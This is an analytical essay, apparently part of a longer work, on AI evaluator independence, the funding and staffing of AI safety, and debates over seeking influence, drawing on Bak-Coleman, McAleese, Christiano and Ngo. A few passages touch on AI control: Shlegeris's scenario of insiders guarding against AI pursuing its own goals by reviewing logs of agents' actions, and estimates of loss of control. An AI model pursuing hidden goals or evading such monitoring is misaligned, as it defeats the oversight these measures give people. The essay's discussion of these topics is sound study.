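One way to tell a positional strategy from a public-good one is to ask whether the organizations that wrote a standard would be worse off if everybody met it. Transluce gains if more evaluators publish their conflicts of interest, because readers will have more confidence in the whole field. But suppose a government accepted only evaluators that meet AEF-1. The Forum's members would qualify at once because they wrote the rules around practices they already knew, while a newcomer might need lawyers and a year of preparation. The members would then have a reason to make the next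 version harder to meet.

People who write standards can also benefit from what they leave out. A group of evaluators that recruits heavily from AI companies has an interest in mild rules about former employers, and AI companies have an interest in phrases like "where appropriate". In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU code, while most other participants had far less opportunity to speak. The drafters needed to hear from the developers, who know most about their own systems, but that expertise also lets a company argue persuasively that a demanding rule would be impractical.

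The EU code is less of a threat to small companies than some other rules are, because its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. It also creates customers for evaluators, since it calls for independent testing.

### The dispute over independence

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent in any sense the public would recognize. He was responding to the Forum's open letter asking companies to rely on embedded evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who has worked at OpenAI, a university center funded by effective altruists, and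 a philanthropic fund from the same movement. Bak-Coleman accepts that a few of the twelve groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, do not fit this pattern.

He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity founded on oil money paying the groups that inspect the wells. Few people would think the nonprofit in the middle solved the problem. Medical researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem and found that studies sponsored by a drug or device maker favor the sponsor's product more often than other studies do.

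Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator's independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement. METR applies almost the same test in its own policy, asking staff whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment "materially less" after reading the full details of their conflicts. Bak-Coleman does not show that any evaluator changed a finding to suit a donor, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are evidence against such crude bias.

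METR has disclosed some of these ties. Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw.

Transluce received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from AI companies themselves and, as of the policy's last update in November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation. It refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control, holds no shares in AI developers, and bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a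 significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse.

These rules deal well with direct pressure. No Anthropic employee can legitimately tell Transluce what to conclude, and readers know where to look for bias. But an organization that gets nearly a third of its income from one company's staff might hesitate to publish something that would anger most of them or lower the value of their shares. Transluce also counts people as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the two percentages exclude gifts from former employees. They also exclude gifts from outside investors in AI companies.

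Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, turned from the funders to the text of AEF-1. He found several gaps:

- *Past and future jobs:* The checklist asks about simultaneous employment, but not about a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.
- *Competitors:* AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation, but does not expressly forbid control by its rival. OpenAI chose the interpretability company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025.
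- *Donors:* A donor can hold an undisclosed stake in an AI company.
- *Future access:* No disclosure rule can stop a company from rewarding a kind evaluator with another invitation.

The Goodfire case shows only a possible conflict of interest. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements do not suggest that Anthropic controls the firm.

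Bak-Coleman's best example of the gap on jobs comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures as his source, but the checklist didn't require them. A less scrupulous evaluator could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning the talks.

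The Forum could close this gap easily, because PNAS asks for disclosure and does not ban people with recent industry jobs. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a frontier company, so a four-year ban would leave evaluators with less of the expertise they need to make good use of access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said of embedded evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A better conflict-of-interest policy would not settle whether the tests are good enough, a doubt that Huo (2026) raises alongside the question of independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

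### Who should pay

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, testing its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly, while conceding that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

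Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which may make it bolder than a nonprofit with a single large customer. But it also sells its own clients services built on Claude, so a harsh report could hurt that business too. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent, which it took to mean that they should not own shares in the company. Accenture may well meet that condition, but it still has a stake in Claude's success through the services it sells.

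METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Taking no payment moves the problem from the company to METR's donors. The table compares the main ways of paying for evaluations.

| Who pays | Example | Who can stop the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under evaluation | Accenture at Anthropic | That company | The evaluator wants the next contract |
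| Donors | METR and Transluce | The donors | Some donors work for AI companies or own shares in them |
| Several companies together | A proposed AI Assessment Fund | The companies as a group | The group may prefer lenient evaluators |
| Taxpayers | The UK's AI Security Institute | Ministers and legislators | Priorities change with the government |

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes the AI Assessment Fund. Frontier companies would pay into a common pool, and the Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. No single company could then cut off funding to an evaluator that embarrassed it. But the Forum belongs to the companies, so the fund would be much more independent than a direct contract only if someone else chose the evaluators.

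A voluntary fund also encourages free riding, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join. A compulsory fee would solve both problems. National banks in the United States pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that examines them, and cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Anthropic's comparison with banking would be much closer if AI companies paid for their evaluators in the same way.

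## Where the people and the money go

AI companies, governments and nonprofits compete for the few people who can test a frontier model. The donors who pay evaluators also pay for research, training and lobbying. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a detailed headcount of the field, but it separates technical from non-technical work rather than positional work from public goods. Any estimate of how people divide between positional and public-good work therefore requires roughly re-sorting the technical and non-technical categories.

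### Counting the people

McAleese estimated that in September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He used an AI research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff each had. If an organization also worked on other subjects, he guessed what fraction of its staff to count.

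His totals don't quite match his tables. The rows of the technical table add up to 629 people, or 604 without three groups marked as closed, but the total listed is 645. The non-technical rows add up to 489.

These gaps are small compared with the likely errors in individual entries. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, where the table had 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant questions. The Berkeley researcher mainly objected that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organization that uses the term, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he had counted the staff of AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field.

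In 2022 he counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, but he probably missed more than half of the non-technical ones. His newer data show non-technical work growing by about 30 percent a year, and at that rate 500 people in 2025 would have been about 230 in 2022. The fivefold increase between his two counts is therefore probably an overstatement.

### A low and a high estimate

The quickest way to estimate positional work is to count the safety staff of AI companies. The technical table lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. That makes 90 of the 604, or about 15 percent.

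The four companies' share depends heavily on the Anthropic figure, which looks low. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If just 5 percent of them worked on technical safety, that would be 265 people, and the four companies' share would rise to 38 percent even if no other organization in the table had hired anyone.

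A person's employer is also a poor guide to the kind of work they do. Google DeepMind's staff released Gemma Scope for free, while the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bought advertisements against a congresswoman's bill. METR's evaluators need scarce access to AI models to write their public reports.

A low estimate of the number of people doing positional work includes only those whose main work is to win particular decisions or fill particular posts. In McAleese's tables, these are the staff of advocacy groups and the policy staff of AI companies. A high estimate adds everyone whose work depends on scarce access or prepares others for scarce jobs.

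| Group in the 2025 headcount | People | Low rule | High rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other governance staff, including government bodies | 203 | 0 | 203 |
| Technical safety staff at four AI companies | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Evaluators at METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two training programs, including MATS | 30 | 0 | 30 |
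| Everyone else | 571 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,093 | 99 (9%) | 522 (48%) |

The low figure is almost certainly too low, because the tables leave out the Horizon Institute, ARI, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours and all of Anthropic's policy staff. The high figure is probably too high, because it includes the British engineers who maintain Inspect and governance researchers who mostly publish papers. The total comes to 28 percent if the people whose classification is disputed spend half their time on positional work, but that fraction is a guess.

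By any of these figures, most people in the tables produce public goods. The positional cases get more attention than their headcount would suggest, perhaps because a director's vote is more interesting to read about than a year of software maintenance.

### What the largest grants paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the field's largest private funder. Its annual giving for technical safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017. The OpenAI grant, made mainly to form a partnership, was 70 percent of the 2017 figure. Annual giving peaked at about $82 million in 2021 and fell to about $28 million by 2024.

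The table applies the same two rules to one large grant from each of six years.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | What the money supported | Positional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.6 million | Academic research | No |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | A partnership with a board seat | Yes |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | Policy research and advice | High rule only |
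| 2022 | Redwood Research | $10.7 million | Research on controlling untrustworthy AI | No |
| 2023 | RAND | Over $15 million | Policy research and advice | High rule only |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | Fellows in government | Yes |

Policy research is hard to classify. The Georgetown center, for example, publishes reports that anyone can use, but it also gives its staff standing in Washington. Helen Toner worked there while she sat on OpenAI's board.

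Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to tax data in GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, the foundation's three largest recipients in 2024 were policy organizations: the Georgetown center ($17.9 million), Horizon ($11.8 million) and RAND ($10.5 million). They received $40 million in total, more than Open Philanthropy gave to all technical safety work that year, though the center and RAND also study other technologies. Only Horizon's 29 percent of the $40 million is positional under the low rule, while all of it is under the high rule.

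Smaller grants follow a similar pattern. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists 50 recent grants. Those that clearly concern AI risk or the supply of people to work on it total about $39 million. Kindora dates them all to 2026, but two paid for MATS's winter 2024–25 program, so many are probably older.

About half of the $39 million went to training, career advice and community groups, including $9.3 million for 80,000 Hours and $4.6 million for MATS. Policy groups got 30 percent, and research got 22 percent, most of it at MIT and Berkeley. The positional share is 31 percent under the low rule, which counts the money for 80,000 Hours and $3 million for ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. It is 78 percent under the high rule.

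Positional strategies receive a larger share of the money than of the people. One reason is that a graduate student who publishes safety research may be paid by a university and not appear in a safety donor's accounts, but almost nobody except safety donors would pay for a fellow in a congressional office to work on AI risk.

Other private donors have given less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, has given about $144 million, and the Future of Life Institute about $39 million. Investors have put about $268 million into startups, such as Goodfire, that sell AI security and interpretability tools. These companies may make AI safer, but their investors expect a return, so the products are mostly private goods that customers have to buy.

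### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

Some observers think government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. That year Britain announced £100 million, or about $125 million, for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. This was more than Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in any single year. Canada, Australia and the European Union followed with their own programs.

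The claim holds for new commitments but not for the total. Government programs come to about $339 million so far:

- *Britain:* $159 million for the institute and its research grants, and $74 million from ARIA, a research agency that pays for work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees
- *United States:* $40 million through the National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA and the standards agency NIST
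- *Canada:* $36.5 million
- *Australia:* $19.7 million
- *European Union:* $9.8 million for its AI Office

Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the short-lived FTX Future Fund have together given at least $506 million. Governments account for about 40 percent of the combined total from governments and these four funders.

Even the 40 percent may overstate governments' share. Their figures are mostly multi-year budgets, counted when ministers announced them, while the philanthropic figures are mostly grants already made. Open Philanthropy's total stops in 2024. Some of the American programs also paid for research on making machine learning reliable in general, which would have interested the government even if it had no fear of catastrophe.

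Britain supplies more than two-thirds of the government money, so the shift depends heavily on one country. Many donations come from AI companies' staff, but none of the government money does.

### Wealth from AI shares

All these sums are tiny compared with the fortunes that AI companies have created. Pollard reports that Anthropic's November 2026 stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014.

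Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the debut price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion would let the board increase the fund's stake to 7 percent, worth about $157 billion.

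Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts. About half of employees take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and Anthropic says all these promises together cover roughly 20 percent of its shares. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the founders for about 7.5, leaving about 7.5 for the employees and the match.

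| Source | Approximate size | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | The founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Anthropic, which would own the fund |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | $110 billion | The employees |
| OpenAI Foundation | About a quarter of OpenAI's shares | Directors who nearly all sit on OpenAI's board |

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organizations in the world. In October 2025, OpenAI valued its foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and the foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and protecting society against AI risks.

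Very little of the Anthropic money has reached charities. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Most of the money isn't meant for AI safety either. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, make large gifts to ordinary nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whom AI displaces. It expects to keep its safety research inside the company because that research also has commercial value. At least one co-founder plans to give to a children's savings program named after President Trump, and charities for global health and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. But if only 5 percent of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would be $5.6 billion,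 or 11 times what the four main philanthropic funders have given so far.

### Control over the gifts

Anthropic would own its fund outright through a limited liability company, a form it chose over a charity so that the fund could switch between different kinds of giving. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. Stockholders also had to approve the plan. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, found experts who thought Anthropic's filings left it wide leeway to judge whether it was benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

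Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This removes the most obvious way to use a charitable fund for positional ends. The restriction does not cover Anthropic's own cash, some of which has already gone to Public First Action, or personal gifts from founders and employees. The fund could also pay for good causes that Anthropic would otherwise have supported, which would leave the company more money for politics.

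The founders' voting majority rests on a separate share, as Zinner explains, so they can give away most of their wealth without giving up control. The company's match consists of Class N shares, so a nonprofit that receives them gets money but almost no influence over Anthropic.

Taxpayers bear part of the cost. A founder who sold $1 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe tax on nearly the whole sum. A founder who gives the shares to charity instead avoids that tax and can also deduct their full market value from other income. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* calls this a double benefit and reports that several members of Congress object to the lost revenue. Shareholders also pay, because the matching shares dilute theirs. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that the cost appears as a charge in the accounts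 Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

### From an early stake to later grants

An early position in a company can pay for public goods years later. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, were among Anthropic's first investors, and Moskovitz was for a time a non-voting board observer. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

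Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Many people would guess that it is Good Ventures, but no one can confirm this from its public filings yet. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists assets of $7.94 billion in the 2024 filing, which covers the year before the transfer.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 as a donation, so it received no shares and had nothing to sell when its seat on the board ended. Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic gave them fewer formal powers but may end up paying for far more research than the $30 million could have. If they had stayed out, Anthropic would probably have found other investors, who would have been less likely to give the profits to AI safety.

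However, the return depends on Anthropic's growth, which Moskovitz now thinks is too fast. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A donor in this situation earns more for safety work when the company grows faster than the donor thinks is safe.

### When AI wealth pays for oversight

Suppose a foundation holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares and gives an evaluator $20 million a year. If a harsh report from the evaluator lowers the share price by 5 percent, the foundation loses $250 million, more than twelve years of the grant. The foundation may welcome the report anyway, and Moskovitz's public criticism suggests that some donors would. But the evaluator's staff can estimate the loss before they write the report, and that could influence what they say.

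This problem affects much of the field. Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main funder, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Transluce already gets more than a third of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. As those employees become able to donate, more evaluators and advocacy groups will probably rely on donors whose wealth depends on the companies these groups watch.

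Relying on a few wealthy donors is risky even when they have no conflict of interest. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, announced plans for about $160 million in grants. It had paid out less than $19 million in named AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients later had to return money. Good Ventures has since stopped funding several smaller causes. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has warned about the risks of depending on a single funder.

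Donations from Anthropic's employees could reduce or worsen nonprofits' dependence on a few large donors. A nonprofit is less likely to lose thousands of separate donors at once than one billionaire, and these donors might support groups that a large foundation finds too small or too strange. Some may fund Anthropic's critics, much as OpenAI employees gave to a candidate whom OpenAI's president was spending money to defeat. But Anthropic's employees work in the same place, hear the same arguments, take advice from the same few people and own the same stock. If a thousand of them agree about which criticisms of Anthropic are reasonable, they could have nearly the same effect on a nonprofit as a single donor with that view.

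Employees' gifts may also be harder to trace. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that offer donor-advised funds, accounts that people donate to and then recommend grants from. Donors can often make these grants anonymously, so even an evaluator with a strict disclosure policy may not know how much of its income comes from the staff of a company it tests.

Foundations can reduce the conflict by selling their AI shares early and diversifying, though they then miss any later gains on those shares. An evaluator can cap the share of its budget donated by people tied to any one company. Government funding also helps, although a government that wants its own AI companies to win may be as reluctant as a shareholder to hear bad news about them.

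The shortage of people will also limit what more money can do. Giving 1 percent of the founders' pledge to AI safety each year would provide $1.1 billion a year, enough to employ about 5,600 people at $200,000 each, or five times the whole field in McAleese's count. Unless donors first pay to train many more people, much of the new money would go into bidding for the same few hundred researchers, and the AI companies could outbid nearly everyone.

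## When seeking position is justified

A funder with new money for AI safety can spend it on influence or on work that everyone can use. The case for buying influence rests on four premises:

1. A few people will make the decisions that determine how dangerous AI becomes.
2. Companies and governments will not adopt good safety methods unless someone in power pushes for them.
3. If a safety-minded person does not take the seat, someone worse will.
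4. Whoever takes the seat will keep both its power and the aim of using it for safety.

A seat is worth seeking only if all four conditions are roughly true of it. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 percent.

### Whether a few people will decide

Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of its general vote, and a small board oversees OpenAI. But other people can overrule these groups. OpenAI's staff forced its directors to take Sam Altman back in 2023, and in November 2026 voters rejected nearly every data center on the ballot. Courts, legislatures and armies will probably demand a larger say as AI becomes more powerful, so a seat that looks decisive today may matter much less in five years.

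The main argument for seeking position is that important decisions may come too fast for most outsiders to take part. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, guesses that AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks that if the resulting feedback is strong enough, algorithms could then improve more in six months than they have in nearly a decade. A legislature can easily take more than six months to pass a bill.

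Christiano's forecast is a reason to want some careful people inside the AI companies before automation arrives, especially people with a say over how models are trained and used internally. But it does not show that a company can solve the problem alone, and Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need coordination within and between countries.

### Whether good methods need a push

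Companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback without anyone on their boards demanding it, but they have been slower to adopt methods that cost money and don't appeal to customers. A board seat is therefore most valuable when a method would improve safety but hurt the business.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a careless company in a hurry, where only ten employees worry seriously about AI pursuing goals of its own. They have perhaps 3 percent of the company's computing power and very little political capital. Any safety measure they add must use few resources and stay out of their colleagues' way, or the colleagues will remove it. He still thinks the ten could reduce the risk substantially.

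Several readers of *Ten people on the inside* found this too hopeful. One argued that almost every useful measure disturbs someone else's work, and that the group would probably get 0.3 percent of the computing power. The one exception he allowed was having the team review afterward what the company's AI agents had done, using records of their actions. Another pointed out that 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team and then failed to deliver.

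The disagreement about computing power matters less than it seems, because both sides expect the insiders to depend on methods that already require few resources. Shlegeris expects most people worried about catastrophe to be outside such a company, and wants them to develop methods that the ten insiders can bring in. On this account, a few jobs inside the company and a lot of public research are worth more together than either alone. The first few safety staff at a company also matter more than later ones. One commenter on the essay notes that the argument does not apply to Anthropic, which already has many people who would try to implement reasonable safeguards.

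### Who would otherwise hold the seat

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about the race to build very powerful AI. Fortune (2026) summarized the theory behind wanting to win that race as the belief that no rival will act as responsibly. But people at several companies can believe this about themselves at the same time, and each can then treat the others as a reason to hurry.

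*What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) argues that researchers who said they were motivated by safety have already excused their work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and he expects that the team justified the launch this way. But the people most likely to do it instead were also researchers who said they were motivated by safety, and they were making the same excuse. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI's safety work to DeepMind and helped persuade it to build large language models. If safety researchers at three companies each assume that the other two will go ahead, all three can end up doing something none of them wanted.

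Readers of the first essay in Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, doubted that a better course had been available. One thought that improving AI had been much easier than aligning it, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race toward it. Another said that many readers would consider the world better off with Anthropic, since whatever company took its place would probably have done less alignment research.

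Ngo's objection is strongest against starting a company or project, because this adds a competitor that might not otherwise have existed. It is weaker against taking a board seat, because someone will fill the seat whether or not a safety group supplies a candidate. The group only has to compare its candidate with the likely alternative.

### Keeping the power and the aim

OpenAI's 2023 directors and its superalignment team both found that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. People can also keep the power but gradually stop wanting to use it. A commenter under *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suspects that almost everyone thinks they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them. They cannot all be right, because the total influence given within a group must equal the total received.

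Ngo offers himself as an example. He found that he had once voted down an essay about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and thinks he did it because he feared alienating OpenAI. He now finds this horrifying. Nobody had ordered him to protect the company, so a rule against improper pressure would not have helped.

The commenter under *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suggests some precautions for people who take such jobs anyway. They could live well below their salary and save the rest, so that they can afford to quit. They could also keep enough friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them leave. These steps are easy and probably help, but they rely on employees to notice when a line has been crossed, and by then their judgment may have changed.

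If many people in influential positions work at the same organization, their judgment may change together. *Have we already lost?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from a large minority in 2024. If Anthropic stopped pursuing its mission, the safety community could lose most of that talent at once, however careful each employee had been.

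### Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a recent test of all four premises. He joined in September 2026, five years after leaving OpenAI. The foundation announced that he would also serve on its Safety and Security Committee and observe the company's board without a vote. He put the risk of a permanent loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company "rises to the occasion".

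The committee has substantial formal authority. A commenter under Christiano's statement quotes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another commenter points out that most of the danger would come from training and internal use, before any release. Christiano is one of only two directors who serve on the nonprofit's board and not the company's, so he has fewer divided duties than most of his colleagues, but they can outvote him.

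The seat gives OpenAI the benefit of Christiano's judgment, but it also leaves the US government with less of it. Although he still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all the center's OpenAI-related work and all its model evaluations.

Readers also asked whether he would speak up if things went wrong. When he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard exit agreement, which forbade criticism. He had not said so publicly until they asked. He said he owned no OpenAI shares. One reader who had counted his silence against him found his explanation reasonable.

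Ngo objected much more strongly. In a comment on the statement, he wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with too little integrity. He also gave up his membership of Constellation, a research center where Christiano's views are influential. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with a division of labor in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and lose much of their public voice, while others stay independent. That seems right as long as enough capable people choose independence. Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI by behavior that outsiders can verify, which is also the fairest way to judge his decision.

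### Ngo's argument about power

Ngo's objection to one appointment follows from a general argument he first made while working at OpenAI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, hiring people who share the community's concerns, and trying to prevent the release of research or models. He does not accuse anyone of selfishness and accepts that nobody can achieve much without some power.

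He thinks the community does more of this than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members judge actions by their consequences, and power helps them achieve almost any outcome. They feel that time is short and nobody else will act. They have concentrated on elites, partly because the risks they fear are abstract.

Ngo argues that the world defends itself against people who gather power. Outsiders cannot check these people's motives, so they look at who would end up stronger. He counts several reactions to AI safety as such defenses, including conspiratorial journalism, the movement for open-source AI and attacks on billionaire philanthropy. Each may be tolerable, but together they damage the community's reputation and divide people into camps.

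Finally, he claims that these contests will get harder to win. Early on, safety advocates could help found three leading AI companies because few other people thought control over AI was worth fighting for. As more people see its value, some who are extremely good at winning power will join in. The fight over New York's 12th district fits this prediction well.

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* proposes two remedies. The first is to pursue legitimacy by informing the public and building safeguards against anyone, including the safety community, holding too much power. The second is to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI, because Ngo expects capable people to take the risks seriously once they become obvious.

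Ngo later added that people should stop believing it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome. That belief makes them want to control anyone who might spoil the plan, which provokes resistance and makes them want more control. Instead, he wants them to make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates. Most public goods fit this description. For example, a published safety method helps only those who choose to use it.

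### Replies to Ngo

Some readers thought Ngo's term covered too much. One asked whether a woman who goes to networking events to find a job in housing policy is seeking power. Ngo compared this to asking whether one grain of sand is a heap. One event is insignificant, but others will notice someone who takes every chance to impress the most powerful people she can find. Another reader observed that legitimacy is also a kind of power, and suggested asking how many purposes the power could serve. The authority to stop unsafe releases is useful mainly for safety, whereas a large fund or a bloc of loyal officials could serve almost any goal. This distinction explains why an observer might trust a narrow veto but distrust a general majority.

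A more serious objection, from a later review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, is that Ngo greatly underestimated how hard it would be to avoid political polarization in the United States. The reviewer thought any prominent issue would divide the parties unless the country changed how it votes, for example by adopting proportional representation. If so, safety groups must choose between keeping AI obscure, which makes laws hard to pass, and making it prominent, which makes it partisan.

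If the reviewer is right, modest behavior offers less protection than Ngo hoped. But his other point still holds, because spending on a contest encourages opponents to spend more. The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Few Republicans in Congress backed frontier safety bills, but both AI campaign networks supported candidates from both parties.

Legitimacy may also require building a broad coalition before raising the alarm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the community raised the alarm first, without a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. The article suggests that a violent attack by someone who shared those fears may have been a foreseeable result. More research alone would not fill this gap, because frightened people also need something lawful and useful to do.

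### From virtue to harder tests

Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, divided the history of AI safety and effective altruism into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they founded organizations and looked for a few enormous successes. In the third, their actions began to affect whole countries, so the effects had to be good as well as large. As a warning, he cites environmentalism, which he blames for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power.

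Ngo reasoned that a failed start-up loses its investors' money, while a badly designed law can do damage for decades. Politics also has few clear lines for judging when someone has gone too far. He concluded that people working at this scale need good character and should do the right things for the right reasons. A reader, Raemon, commented on the talk that "be virtuous" is not enough guidance for deciding what to do.

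By August 2026 Ngo had become much harsher and also more specific. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* concludes that alignment researchers did so much to speed up AI that their community has "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He still does not object to people who care about alignment having power, provided they are honest about it and have the integrity to match. He proposes three tests:

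- People should choose as if they were deciding for many others in a similar position. Someone who would not want fifty colleagues to join a company to soften its behavior should hesitate to join it.
- They should publish the beliefs on which a decision depends, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be false or when their reasons change.
- They should sometimes give up money, prestige or power, as MIRI did when it stopped publishing most of its research.

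Jan Kulveit, of the research group ACS, replied that the world rarely rewards restraint. He wrote that at a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their thoughts. The group published none of them, and later had trouble keeping people and raising money. He also argued that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity, is famous for leaving OpenAI, and that a wiser Kokotajlo who never joined would have struggled to get anyone's attention.

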